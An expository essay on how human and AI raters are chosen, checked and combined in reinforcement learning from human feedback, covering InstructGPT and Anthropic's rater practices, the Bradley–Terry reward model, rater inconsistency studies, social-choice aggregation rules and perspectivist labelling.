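When raters judge whether a dose of medicine is safe, better raters make the labels more accurate. If three raters are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If each is right 95 percent of the time, the majority is right more than 99 percent of the time. A team can find such raters by including some doses whose safety is already well established and checking the raters' answers, much as the key in the barrel confirmed the judgment of Sancho's relatives. The team should also tell raters the patient's weight and kidney function, because a pharmacist who has to guess these may do no better than anyone else.

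The right raters for the offensive joke depend on the claim. Someone who knows the community's slang can prevent a mistake about a reclaimed slur. To learn what share of the community takes offence, though, the team needs a representative sample of members, because a panel chosen for discernment would give the wrong share. To judge whether people *ought* to be offended, the team would have to choose raters with good moral judgement, and by choosing them it would already have taken a side on that question.

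The reader is the best judge of whether the tone is pleasant. Screening out raters who click carelessly or answer inconsistently makes the record of people's tastes more accurate, but it can't make one taste correct for everyone. A panel of experienced editors might all find the warm reply cloying, and it could still soothe the user who was panicking about her presentation. The editors would be useful if they could predict which readers will like which replies, which the team could check by asking the readers.

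## The raters behind InstructGPT and what their verdicts measured

Hume's true judges qualify by noticing what is in a work. OpenAI described InstructGPT in 2022, and it had chosen the raters partly by whether they agreed with its own researchers. A month later Anthropic published a different method, in which raters decided for themselves what counted as a helpful answer. Both companies fitted a reward model to the verdicts in much the same way, but their raters were answering different questions.

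### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose their raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which only continued text, into a model that followed instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They also ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings.

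Applicants took a screening test. According to Coyne, OpenAI compared their rankings with its researchers', graded the answers they wrote to sensitive prompts, and tested whether they could spot sensitive speech. It generally turned away people who agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time. Once hired, raters followed written instructions and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room.

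Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this training aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, not with human values in general. OpenAI also says its customers influenced the data, and acknowledges that none of these influences guarantees a match with the preferences of any broader group.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. The raters asked a model for help with any task they liked and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. Anthropic selected raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. It banned a few for very poor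 work but did not filter the rest by agreement, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking.

Both papers report how often people chose the same answer, and so does *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper in which raters compared summaries.

| Project | Whose verdicts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | Raters with one another | 72% |
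| Summaries, 2020 | Raters with researchers | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Screened raters who produced the training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Unscreened raters who produced none of it | 77.3% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Raters with researchers | about 63% |

Two people guessing between two answers agree half the time, so Anthropic's 63 percent is only about a quarter of the way from chance to full agreement. The screened InstructGPT raters were a little under halfway. Anthropic's comparisons may have been harder, and its researchers had not told the raters what to mean by "helpful", so the lower figure doesn't show that Anthropic hired worse raters.

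OpenAI's unscreened raters agreed with one another more than its screened raters did, so there is no sign here that screening raised agreement, although the two groups may have judged different answers. The unscreened raters also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. This second result was a useful check because *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), on an earlier OpenAI project, had warned that a model's success with the raters who trained it shows only that it has learned to satisfy them.

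Discussion can also produce high agreement. In the summary project, researchers agreed with one another on about 65 percent of the hardest comparisons and 80 percent of the easiest, but on about 95 percent of those they had discussed. The higher rate could mean that the discussions revealed oversights, or that one researcher persuaded the others.

Results on TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite common misconceptions, are better evidence that the ratings carried some information about truth. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Some of that gain may have come from imitating the example answers, but Anthropic's large models also improved on TruthfulQA without being trained on example answers in this way. Even so, Bai and colleagues did not focus on honesty, because they thought techniques other than pure human feedback might teach it more effectively.

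These are historical cases, and much less is public about how companies choose and check raters in 2025 and 2026. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes agreement among raters and agreement with experts as the two standard criteria for screening. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) gather public reports that large AI companies hire raters through outside vendors and that some rating platforms have tens of thousands of workers. The reports rarely include who does which task or what they have seen beforehand, so the agreement rates from 2022 may not describe today's raters.

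### Three jobs a rater can do

Coyne argues that raters can do three different jobs, and that developers seldom make clear which one they want. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may have authority, so that their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree with it.

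The difference matters most when a designer thinks a rater is wrong. If the rater's job is to extend the designer's judgement, the designer can overrule her. If she is supplying evidence, the designer ought to consider that she may know better. If she is one of a panel with authority, the designer should normally accept the panel's decision, much as a losing candidate accepts an election result. Coyne explains what each job implies for the rest of the process.

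| Job | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Designers' own labels, agreement among raters | One majority label is usually enough |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Agreement among raters | One majority label is usually enough |
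| Give evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | The share who say yes |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | Whatever rule is fair, often majority vote |

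Raters can agree on a factual verdict and still be wrong, for instance if they all use the same incorrect dosage table. Coyne's advice on checking such verdicts needs a qualification, because he takes agreement to suggest that raters are converging on a real standard. The team can check verdicts better with questions whose answers it has established in some other way.

Coyne reads the InstructGPT raters as an extension of their designers' judgement. OpenAI picked people who ranked answers as its researchers did, and it settled edge cases for them. But it also asked applicants how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups, as if it wanted knowledge that the researchers lacked. Some of its instructions told raters to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whether to apply the company's idea of harm, the public's or their own. Coyne suspects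 that such vague instructions partly explain why raters often agree so little.

He interprets Anthropic's raters as providing evidence, because the company left them to think for themselves. But Anthropic also ran a chat channel where raters could discuss hard cases, and this made their judgement less independent by mixing in the designers' own.

Coyne counts both as minor cases of a project undermining itself. This seems too harsh on OpenAI's question about sensitive speech. He accepts that designers may want raters to track a standard other than the designers' own opinions, and that they should then choose raters who can. A researcher who wants a model to avoid slurs, but doesn't know them all, has good reason to hire people who do. The vague instructions are a more serious fault, because nobody can tell afterwards which question a given rater answered.

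Anthropic's decision to let raters interpret "helpful" for themselves created a similar problem, since raters who understood the word differently were judging different qualities of the replies. Anthropic did at least collect verdicts on help and harm separately. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models mainly on one kind of verdict, the models did much worse than chance at predicting the other, because a reply that avoids all harm often fails to help. Separate questions also seem to be clearer to raters. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that raters agreed 69 percent of the time about helpfulness and 67 percent about safety, but only 62 percent when they gave a single overall preference.

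Neither company gave its raters authority in Coyne's sense. He thinks a lone rater has none, and that a group gains it only if its members represent the public and the designers consent to be bound by them. Coyne thinks a company could create a body with independent authority over it, even if the company hires the members and can dismiss them, because governments create agencies that act at arm's length from them. Forty contractors whom a company has picked for agreeing with it do not form such a body.

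Coyne gives the example of asking an authoritative panel whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to discuss it. He recommends consulting the public about this even though there is a fact about who won. The panel's vote could settle what the model is to do, but it would have no bearing on who won. The grounding would be constitutive, because the vote makes it true that the panel chose this policy.

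### Language models as raters

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which Coyne calls a major new trend, a language model rather than a person ranks the answers. In one version, Constitutional AI, people write a set of principles and the model applies them. Coyne thinks the principles extend their writers' judgement, while the model's verdicts are evidence, drawn from its training text, of how people use words like "harmful". What the model judges still depends on how the task is worded. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) prints the instructions its researchers gave to a judge model. They told it to use its overall judgement to decide whether a reply was harmful in one task, and to predict which of two answers Reddit readers would upvote in another. They could check the prediction by counting votes, but vote counts would not show whether a reply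 was harmful.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) describes a test of how closely a model's verdicts match people's. In the test, 468 paid workers scored 900 replies, with about five scores for each reply. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, OpenAI's o3 agreed with the average human score at 0.58, while individual workers agreed with the average of the others at 0.32. The model predicted the workers' average score better than a typical worker did. However, the researchers do not treat the workers' scores as ground truth. When they looked at disagreements between the model and the workers, they tended to side with the model. They suggest that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time, but the researchers' own opinion is not an independent check either.

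### What a 73 percent preference tells the reward model

Whoever supplies the verdicts, developers usually fit the reward model with a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model gives answer *a* a score r_a and answer *b* a score r_b. The predicted chance that a rater prefers *a* to *b* is

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b))).

Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. If the gap is 0, the predicted chance is one half. Writing *p* for the predicted chance and rearranging the formula gives

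r_a − r_b = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

If *p* is 0.73, the gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or 0.99. A 73 percent preference therefore corresponds to a gap of about 1.

To fit the gap to data, suppose that *k* out of *n* verdicts favour *a*. The best gap is the one that makes these verdicts most probable, which means maximising

*k* ln *p* + (*n* − *k*) ln(1 − *p*).

The slope of this expression with respect to the gap is *k* − *np*, which is zero when *p* = *k*/*n*, so the best prediction is the share of verdicts that favoured *a*. A real reward model only approximates this share because it has to fit many pairs of answers at once. The calculation uses no other information about the verdicts, including who gave them and why.

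Suppose that in one large pool of raters, everyone is undecided and has a 73 percent chance of choosing *a* each time someone asks. In another large pool, 73 percent of raters always choose *a* and 27 percent always choose *b*. If a team draws 100 raters at random from each pool and asks each rater once, it should expect about 73 votes for *a* from either pool, with the same scatter around that number. The team could not tell the pools apart even with a million verdicts, one per rater. It would need to ask the same raters the same question again.

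| | Everyone leans 73% towards *a* | 73% certain of *a*, 27% certain of *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of votes for *a* | 73% | 73% |
| Fitted gap | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two different raters agree | 61% | 61% |
| The same rater agrees with her earlier verdict | 61% | 100% |

The 61 percent is the chance that two independent verdicts both favour *a* or both favour *b* (0.73² + 0.27²). The usual measure, agreement between different raters, therefore doesn't help here. The team might get a hint from answers to similar questions, but only if it can assume that a rater treats those questions alike.

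The two pools need different remedies. Suppose that *a* states the right dose of a medicine and *b* a wrong one. If every rater slips 27 percent of the time, asking each rater several times would correct many of the slips. If 27 percent of the raters are using an old dosage table, they will give the same wrong verdict every time until they get a new table. If *a* and *b* differ only in tone, the second pool may contain two groups with stable, opposite tastes, and a single score hides the smaller group's preference.

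The gap also doesn't measure how strong the raters' preferences are. The fitted gap is 4.6 if 99 raters in 100 find *a* very slightly better, but only about 1 if 73 find *a* delightful and 27 find it unbearable.

### Whether a verdict expresses a stable judgement

Few datasets contain the repeated questions needed to separate the two pools. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms, a collection of ratings of how harmful various requests are, because each includes cases where one rater scored the same or similar material more than once.

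In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of similar items that the same rater had scored, and in 136 of these the scores differed by 15 points or more out of 100. This alone proves little, because about half of the 136 pairs contained different replies, which may have deserved different scores. For a stricter test, they used the 44 cases mentioned earlier, in which the prompt, reply and model were the same, and sorted them into four types.

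| Type | What lies behind the verdict | Example, with the rater's two scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | An accurate explanation of whether one may bury a geocache, a container that hobbyists hide for others to find: 89 and 15 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
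| Measurement artifact | Careless reading or confusion about the task | A reply that only repeats the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, in this case an unsettled one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

Genuine preferences may be more common than the single case in the last row suggests, because the table leaves out raters who gave similar scores, as a rater with a settled view would have. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many ratings probably express stable preferences, especially where one answer is clearly better. They would discard non-attitudes, reword the questions that produce constructed preferences, repair the task where artifacts appear, and train on the genuine preferences.

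The geocache case is the most directly relevant to truth. The explanation was equally accurate both times, so if the scores were meant to measure accuracy, at least one was badly wrong. The rater may have had no opinion, as Ghafouri and colleagues conclude, or she may have misread the reply once. They admit that nobody can observe which happened and that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently.

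PluriHarms tested whether wording changed raters' verdicts by examining seven pairs of similar requests, which up to 100 raters had scored for harm. It judged three pairs equivalent, yet a rater's two scores for these pairs differed by more than 30 points 17 percent of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown. In the other four pairs, one request was meant to be more harmful, but 8 percent of the time a rater scored it more than 15 points lower than the other.

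The reactor scores are hard to defend, since both requests are plainly dangerous. But three equivalent pairs is a very small sample, and one researcher decided which requests were equivalent and which were worse. Someone who knows reactors might see a real difference between two requests that look alike to a layman.

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether unstable raters affect the final labels. They sorted the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected across the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random. A low ratio means the rater gave similar scores to requests on the same theme. They classed raters below the median as consistent and those above it as inconsistent.

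The consistent raters scored requests 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated a small rating project by repeatedly drawing five raters for each request and calling the request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6 percent of requests. Their appendix gives only counts, 17 labels flipped with consistent raters alone and 11 with inconsistent raters alone, and does not explain how the 18.6 percent follows from them.

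A deeper problem with the ratio is that a theme can contain both mild and terrible requests. Suppose a rater gives 5 to a question about how to store medicines safely and 95 to a question about how to poison someone with them. She has judged well, but her scores vary widely within the theme of medicines. A rater who gives 90 to anything that mentions medicines looks more consistent. The ratio may therefore favor raters who judge the topic instead of the request, which could also explain why the "consistent" raters were harsher.

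Removing a random half of the raters would also flip some labels, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many. They also had no independent record of which requests were harmful, so they can't say whether the flipped labels were better or worse than the originals. They leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model. The experiment does show that, with five raters per request, some harm labels depend on which raters a team keeps.

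Asking raters the same question twice is a more convincing test than the ratio, and it is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that raters don't just remember their answers. For 10,000 verdicts at 50 cents each, repeating 5 percent would add $250 to the $5,000 total. They also recommend allowing the answer "unsure", which would let people with no opinion say so. Screening raters by age, education, politics or similar traits can't replace the test, because those traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. A rater who passes may still be consistently wrong or be answering a different question from the one asked.

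### Raters under strain

The same rater may also judge differently depending on her state of mind. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters under prolonged stress, perhaps from reading about violence or self-harm, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional reassurance. They have no data from people who compare answers for training. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety raters, who often work for similar vendors.

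They use the Bradley–Terry formula to show why a large number of raters might not remove the effect. Suppose raters would normally split evenly between a reassuring reply and a more direct one, but strain affects one verdict in five and, in those cases, raises the chance of choosing reassurance from 50 to 65 percent. The overall share of verdicts for reassurance then becomes 53 percent, and the gap between the scores rises from 0 to ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. Collecting more verdicts under the same conditions would only make the estimate of 53 percent more precise.

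Training can enlarge the effect of a gap as small as 0.12. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. In an idealised case with a penalty of strength λ, the gap multiplies the odds of producing the reassuring reply by exp(0.12/λ), so the odds more than triple if λ is 0.1. All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured how large the shift is among real raters, or whether there is one.

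If the shift exists, its effect on a verdict depends on the claim. A strained rater who finds a reply soothing is right about how it feels to her that afternoon, but her verdict may be poor evidence of how it will feel to a rested reader.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for verdicts that drift during a shift or after a run of distressing prompts, even after allowing for changes in topic, instructions and model. The repeated questions that reveal non-attitudes could also help, but only if the team spaces them well. A rater who sees the same pair of replies twice in one bad afternoon may choose the same one both times, so the team should also ask her on a morning when she has read nothing upsetting.

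## Combining the verdicts of raters who want different things

Even careful, rested and consistent raters disagree if they want different things from an answer. A company that trains one model for all of them has to combine their verdicts. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows which voting rule the usual training method follows.

### A college adviser rated by its users

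They imagine a company that builds an assistant to help high-school students apply to college and trains it on customers' ratings. Most of the customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for students from poor families, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This makes the answers slightly better for most users, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

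None of these raters made a mistake. Each said which answer suited her, but the reward model received only the request and the answers, not the family's income. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the ratings but is not an input to the reward model. This includes a rater's mood and the question she thought she was answering.

Suppose a hundred students rank three answers to a request for help with applications. Answer *a* covers essays, *c* covers the grant, and *b* covers both. Sixty well-off students rank *a* over *b* over *c*, and forty poorer students rank *b* over *c* over *a*.

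Majority vote puts *a* first, since it beats each of its rivals by 60 to 40. But all hundred students prefer *b* to *c*, so *b* has the highest average win rate, 0.7 (the average of 0.4 and 1), compared with 0.6 for *a* and 0.2 for *c*. Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that here gives an answer two points for each student who ranks it first and one for each who ranks it second, so *b* gets 140 points, *a* 120 and *c* 40.

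Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula also ranks answers by Borda count, so it would put *b* first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score raises an answer's predicted win rate against every rival, so of any two answers, the one that wins more often on average must have the higher score.

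The fit gets these averages right but can get every single pair wrong, because it has only one score for each answer.

| Pair | Students who prefer the first answer | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 60% | 42% |
| *a* and *c* | 60% | 78% |
| *b* and *c* | 100% | 82% |

The reward model therefore predicts that most students prefer *b* to *a*, although most prefer *a*.

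### When the Borda result holds

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real projects meet none of these conditions exactly, and the winner can change when the conditions don't hold.

If the company compares only *a* with *b*, then *a* comes first. So including *c*, which no student ranks first, changes which of the other two wins. Adding near-copies can also change the winner. Suppose the model also writes three paraphrases of *a*, and the students are evenly split between the four versions. Each version then has an average win rate of 0.54, while *b* falls to 0.52. No student has changed her mind, but *a* now wins because the model wrote it four times. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though someone still has to decide how similar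 two answers must be to count as close.

A real reward model also can't set each answer's score independently, because it scores new answers using features it has learned. Suppose a very crude model uses only length, and *a* has 300 words, *b* has 100 and *c* has 110. Students prefer *a* to each of the two much shorter answers by 60 to 40, so the best fit rewards length. The model then ranks *c* above *b*, although every student prefers *b*. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that reward models with more features can also contradict a unanimous preference, but they don't report how often this happens in practice.

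Many developers take the majority label for each pair before fitting a model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals each one beats. Answer *a* beats two rivals, *b* beats one and *c* beats none, so *a* comes first. Taking the majority label, which an engineer might regard as tidying the data, therefore changes the winner even though the hundred rankings and the formula stay the same.

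### How much people care, and what they admit to

Whether *b* is the better compromise depends on how much each student gains or loses. In the original example there are only two options, to mention the grant or not. Suppose reading about it causes each of 80 students one unit of annoyance and gives each of the other 20 a benefit of 50 units. Mentioning it then does far more good than harm, but the comparisons show only an 80 to 20 vote against it.

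Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank answers by average benefit from pooled comparisons alone. The usual method succeeds if individual reactions vary around the average in the same way for every answer, and independently across answers. Information about grants breaks that condition because it matters a lot to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. The researchers also warn that a system that always served the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

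Asking each rater more questions would help here too, as it does in telling undecided raters from divided ones. Halpern and colleagues cite work in which, under some assumptions about how people choose, two comparisons from each rater instead of one are enough to tell an indifferent population from an evenly split one with strong preferences.

Raters may also have a reason to lie. If 21 of the sixty well-off students falsely say that *c* is better than *b*, the average win rate of *b* drops just below 0.6 and their favourite, *a*, wins. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe a similar trick with scores in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. A rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10, and expects two others to give it 6, can pull the average down from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. If the team uses the median instead, the result is 6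 whether she reports 3 or 0. A rater's report of her own preferences is normally reliable, but less so once she knows how the team will use it.

### A range of scores instead of one

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the range is a bell curve whose center and width the model sets for each answer. Training adjusts the curves until the chance that a random draw from one answer's curve exceeds a draw from another's matches the raters' choices.

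This version can reproduce all three preference rates in the student example. Answers *b* and *c* have narrow curves close together, with *b* just ahead, and *a* has a wide curve whose middle is slightly higher than theirs. A company that ranks answers by the middle of the curve chooses *a*, while a cautious one that ranks them by the low end chooses *b*.

They tested the idea on Anthropic's ratings, in which raters had judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They did not tell the reward model which criterion each rater had used. They then gave it pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often it scored the harmful reply above the safe one.

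| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Picks the more helpful reply to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness ratings only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness ratings only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, both, ranked by the low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several score levels, both, ranked by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the best case, caution roughly halved the failures and lowered helpfulness by about two points. The ranges also showed that something was missing from the data. In the bell-curve version, the text of the replies explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77 percent for harmlessness alone, but only 53 percent for the mixture. However, a wide range doesn't show why raters differ, because opposed tastes, two readings of the instructions and carelessness can all produce one.

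### Keeping the raters apart

Other methods record who gave each verdict. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) trains a model that processes each text once for all raters but predicts each rater's label separately, and the same approach can give each rater her own reward model. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement, describes later methods that represent each rater by a list of numbers, which makes it possible to model thousands of people who have each rated only a few items. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how often they agree with one another, which could separate the two kinds of student without data on their incomes.

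Once a team can predict individual verdicts, it has to choose how to use them. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method in which a developer allots jury seats to raters with particular characteristics. The system repeatedly fills those seats with matching raters from the data, predicts how each would vote, and reports a typical result across the juries.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) instead fits a separate reward model for each group and trains the language model to maximize the lowest average reward among the groups. This follows the egalitarian rule that a society should do the best it can for whoever is worst off.

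Conitzer and colleagues draw on social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. They suggest three places to use an explicit voting rule. Several raters could rank the same answers, and the rule would combine their rankings into one to train on. A model of individual preferences could predict the scores that a representative sample of the public would give, and the rule would combine those scores into a reward. Or a simulated vote could choose the answer itself, either as an example for the model to imitate or each time a user asks something. This vote could also pick several winners, to be presented together as typical answers.

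Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues describe, looks for a model whose answers win at least half the votes against those of any rival model, without using scores. The ideal model always gives the same answer if that answer beats every other, but it varies its answers if *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*.

| Method | Result for the hundred students | How it treats disagreement |
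|---|---|---|
| Majority label for each pair | *a* | As error, which it discards |
| One pooled reward model | *b* | As random error around a shared score, though dissenting votes still move the score |
| Range of scores | *a* by the middle, *b* by the low end | As information, without saying who disagrees |
| Reward model for each rater | None until the team adds a rule | As information about each person |
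| Jury, half from each group | *a* and *b* tie at 50 to 50 | As information, weighted by the seats |
| Max-min over the two groups | *b* | As information about who loses |
| Explicit voting rule | *b* by Borda, *a* by Copeland | As information, used as the rule directs |
| Nash learning | *a* | As information about how many prefer each answer |

The max-min result assumes that first, second and third places are worth two, one and zero points. Whichever group scores lower then gets one point from *b* and none from *a* or *c*. A model that can vary its answers could do better by giving *a* one time in three and *b* otherwise, which gives both groups an average of 1⅓ points. The max-min rule ignores group size, so a very small group with unusual tastes could have as much influence as everybody else together.

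A jury's result depends on who chooses its members. If well-off students hold six of the ten seats, *a* wins, and if they hold four, *b* wins. The developer can at least see that choice and defend it, whereas few people would notice the choice built into the pooled reward model.

Social choice theory doesn't identify a single correct way to combine people's rankings. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options, and three respectable voting rules pick three different winners. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any rule for combining rankings that meets a short list of reasonable conditions must make one voter a dictator. One of those conditions is that the group's choice between *a* and *b* should not depend on what people think of *c*, and the pooled reward model fails it.

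### A wrong deadline in answer *a*

Suppose that *a* tells students to apply by 15 January, when the deadline is 1 January. The students were thinking about essays and grants, and nobody looked up the date, so their rankings stay the same and every method in the table gives the same result as before. Five of the methods can train the model to give the wrong date. Those that choose *b* avoid the mistake only by luck, because they would also have chosen *b* if the mistake had been there.

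If 25 of the well-off students know the deadline, they may move *a* to last place, and *b* will then beat it by 65 to 35. But the company would see the same numbers if 25 students had decided they cared more about grants. Only someone who knows why the rankings changed can treat the new ones as evidence of an error.

The rankings are good evidence of what these students want. If the company has agreed to be bound by a voting rule, they can also make it true that *b* is the winner, as votes do in an election. But they aren't good evidence for the claim about the deadline, and they can't make it true. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that feedback from a wider range of people will generally be more accurate about truth too, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important. That is plausible if the company asks the group whether the date is right, though checking the college's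 website would be simpler. The company doesn't ask about the date when it collects overall rankings.

### Perspectivism and the single label

Methods that keep raters' verdicts separate belong to a movement called perspectivism. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) argues against datasets that store one majority label for each item. In the paper's weak version of perspectivism, a team collects many verdicts on each item but may still reduce them to one label. In the strong version, the team keeps all the verdicts through training and testing.

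They argue that many items are ambiguous, so raters can differ without anyone being wrong, and that a model trained on majority labels reflects only the majority's view. They add that on hard questions most raters may be wrong and few may be real experts. *Dealing with Disagreements* similarly argues that people whose experience bears on a task, such as labelling aggressive messages, are scarce on rating platforms, so a majority vote will usually go against them.

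These arguments lead to different remedies. If an item has no single right label, the team has reason to keep everyone's verdict. If the majority has outvoted an expert who knows the right label, the team should give her more weight. Basile and colleagues extend their case to medicine, where specialists looked for ischemia (a shortage of blood) in recordings of brain activity. Their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The low figure is a good reason to show a doctor that readers differ, but there is still a right label, because the patient either has ischemia or does not.

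Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, are sympathetic to perspectivism but list several difficulties. Teams have long used agreement to catch careless raters, and perspectivists need another way to tell a dissenter from someone who isn't paying attention. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which raters contradicted themselves about 25 percent of the time, so a model of each rater could learn her slips along with her opinions. Fleisig and colleagues also note that demographic groups explain only part of the disagreement, which is a problem for any jury whose seats are allotted by group, and that most perspectivist papers still test their models against majority labels.

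### Three recent tests

Perspectivists often use hate speech as an example. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts, each labelled by three raters as hateful, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on 48.7 percent of the training posts. In the test set, 42.6 percent of disagreements were only about whether a post was hateful or offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues then trained the same language model in three ways.

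| What the model learned from | Accuracy where raters agreed | Accuracy where they disagreed | Average confidence in errors between hateful and offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80% | 58% | 0.71 |
| Share of raters for each label | 80% | 58% | 0.65 |
| Each rater separately, then averaged | 83% | 55% | 0.50 |

They conclude that no training method can repair these labels and that teams need to change how they collect them, for example by using a graded scale of harm. But accuracy here means matching the majority label, which is a poor target when the raters split. If the wider public is divided 55 to 45 on certain posts, and three random raters split two to one on one of them, a model that perfectly predicted the public's view would match the raters' majority only 55 percent of the time. The confidence figures are more useful. The model trained on majority labels was heavily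 overconfident on contested posts, while the one that learned from separate raters was less overconfident.

The raters also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Among pairs who split between hateful and offensive, 58 percent shared more than half of their highlighted words, and some highlighted exactly the same words. This makes careless reading a less likely explanation for those pairs. They may have had different thresholds for hate, or the instructions may not have defined the difference between the two labels.

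In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysians accept as many of the three answers to each question as they liked. Three of the 20 judged each of the 107 questions. On 79 percent of the questions, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three raters, so a method that keeps only the top answer would discard one that a majority accepted. The answer in one position came top on only 14 questions, but a majority accepted it on 73.

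The 79 percent is weaker evidence of shared outlooks than it looks. Participants accepted about 65 percent of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80 percent of questions would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because some rejected answers made good sense from a local or practical point of view. The result does show that a second-best answer can still be acceptable, which a forced choice can't record.

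Chua and colleagues illustrate this with the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, formed in 1963. Both dates can be correct because "independence" can refer to either event, as a contextualist would say, but 1948 would be wrong however many people accepted it. A good answer can give both dates and explain them, which is more useful than reporting what share of raters preferred each.

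Automated raters can also learn to predict how people's verdicts split instead of picking a winner. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to state what percentage of people would prefer one answer to another. They penalised each prediction by the square of its distance from an individual verdict, counted as 1 for the first answer or 0 for the second. The average penalty is always lowest when the prediction matches the actual share. In the student example, where 60 percent prefer *a* to *b*, a prediction of 60 percent has an average penalty of 0.24, while certainty that *a* wins has one of 0.40. Compared with earlier methods, the training reduced squared error by 18 to 51 percent and calibration error, the gap between stated and actual percentages, by 4 to 45 percent.

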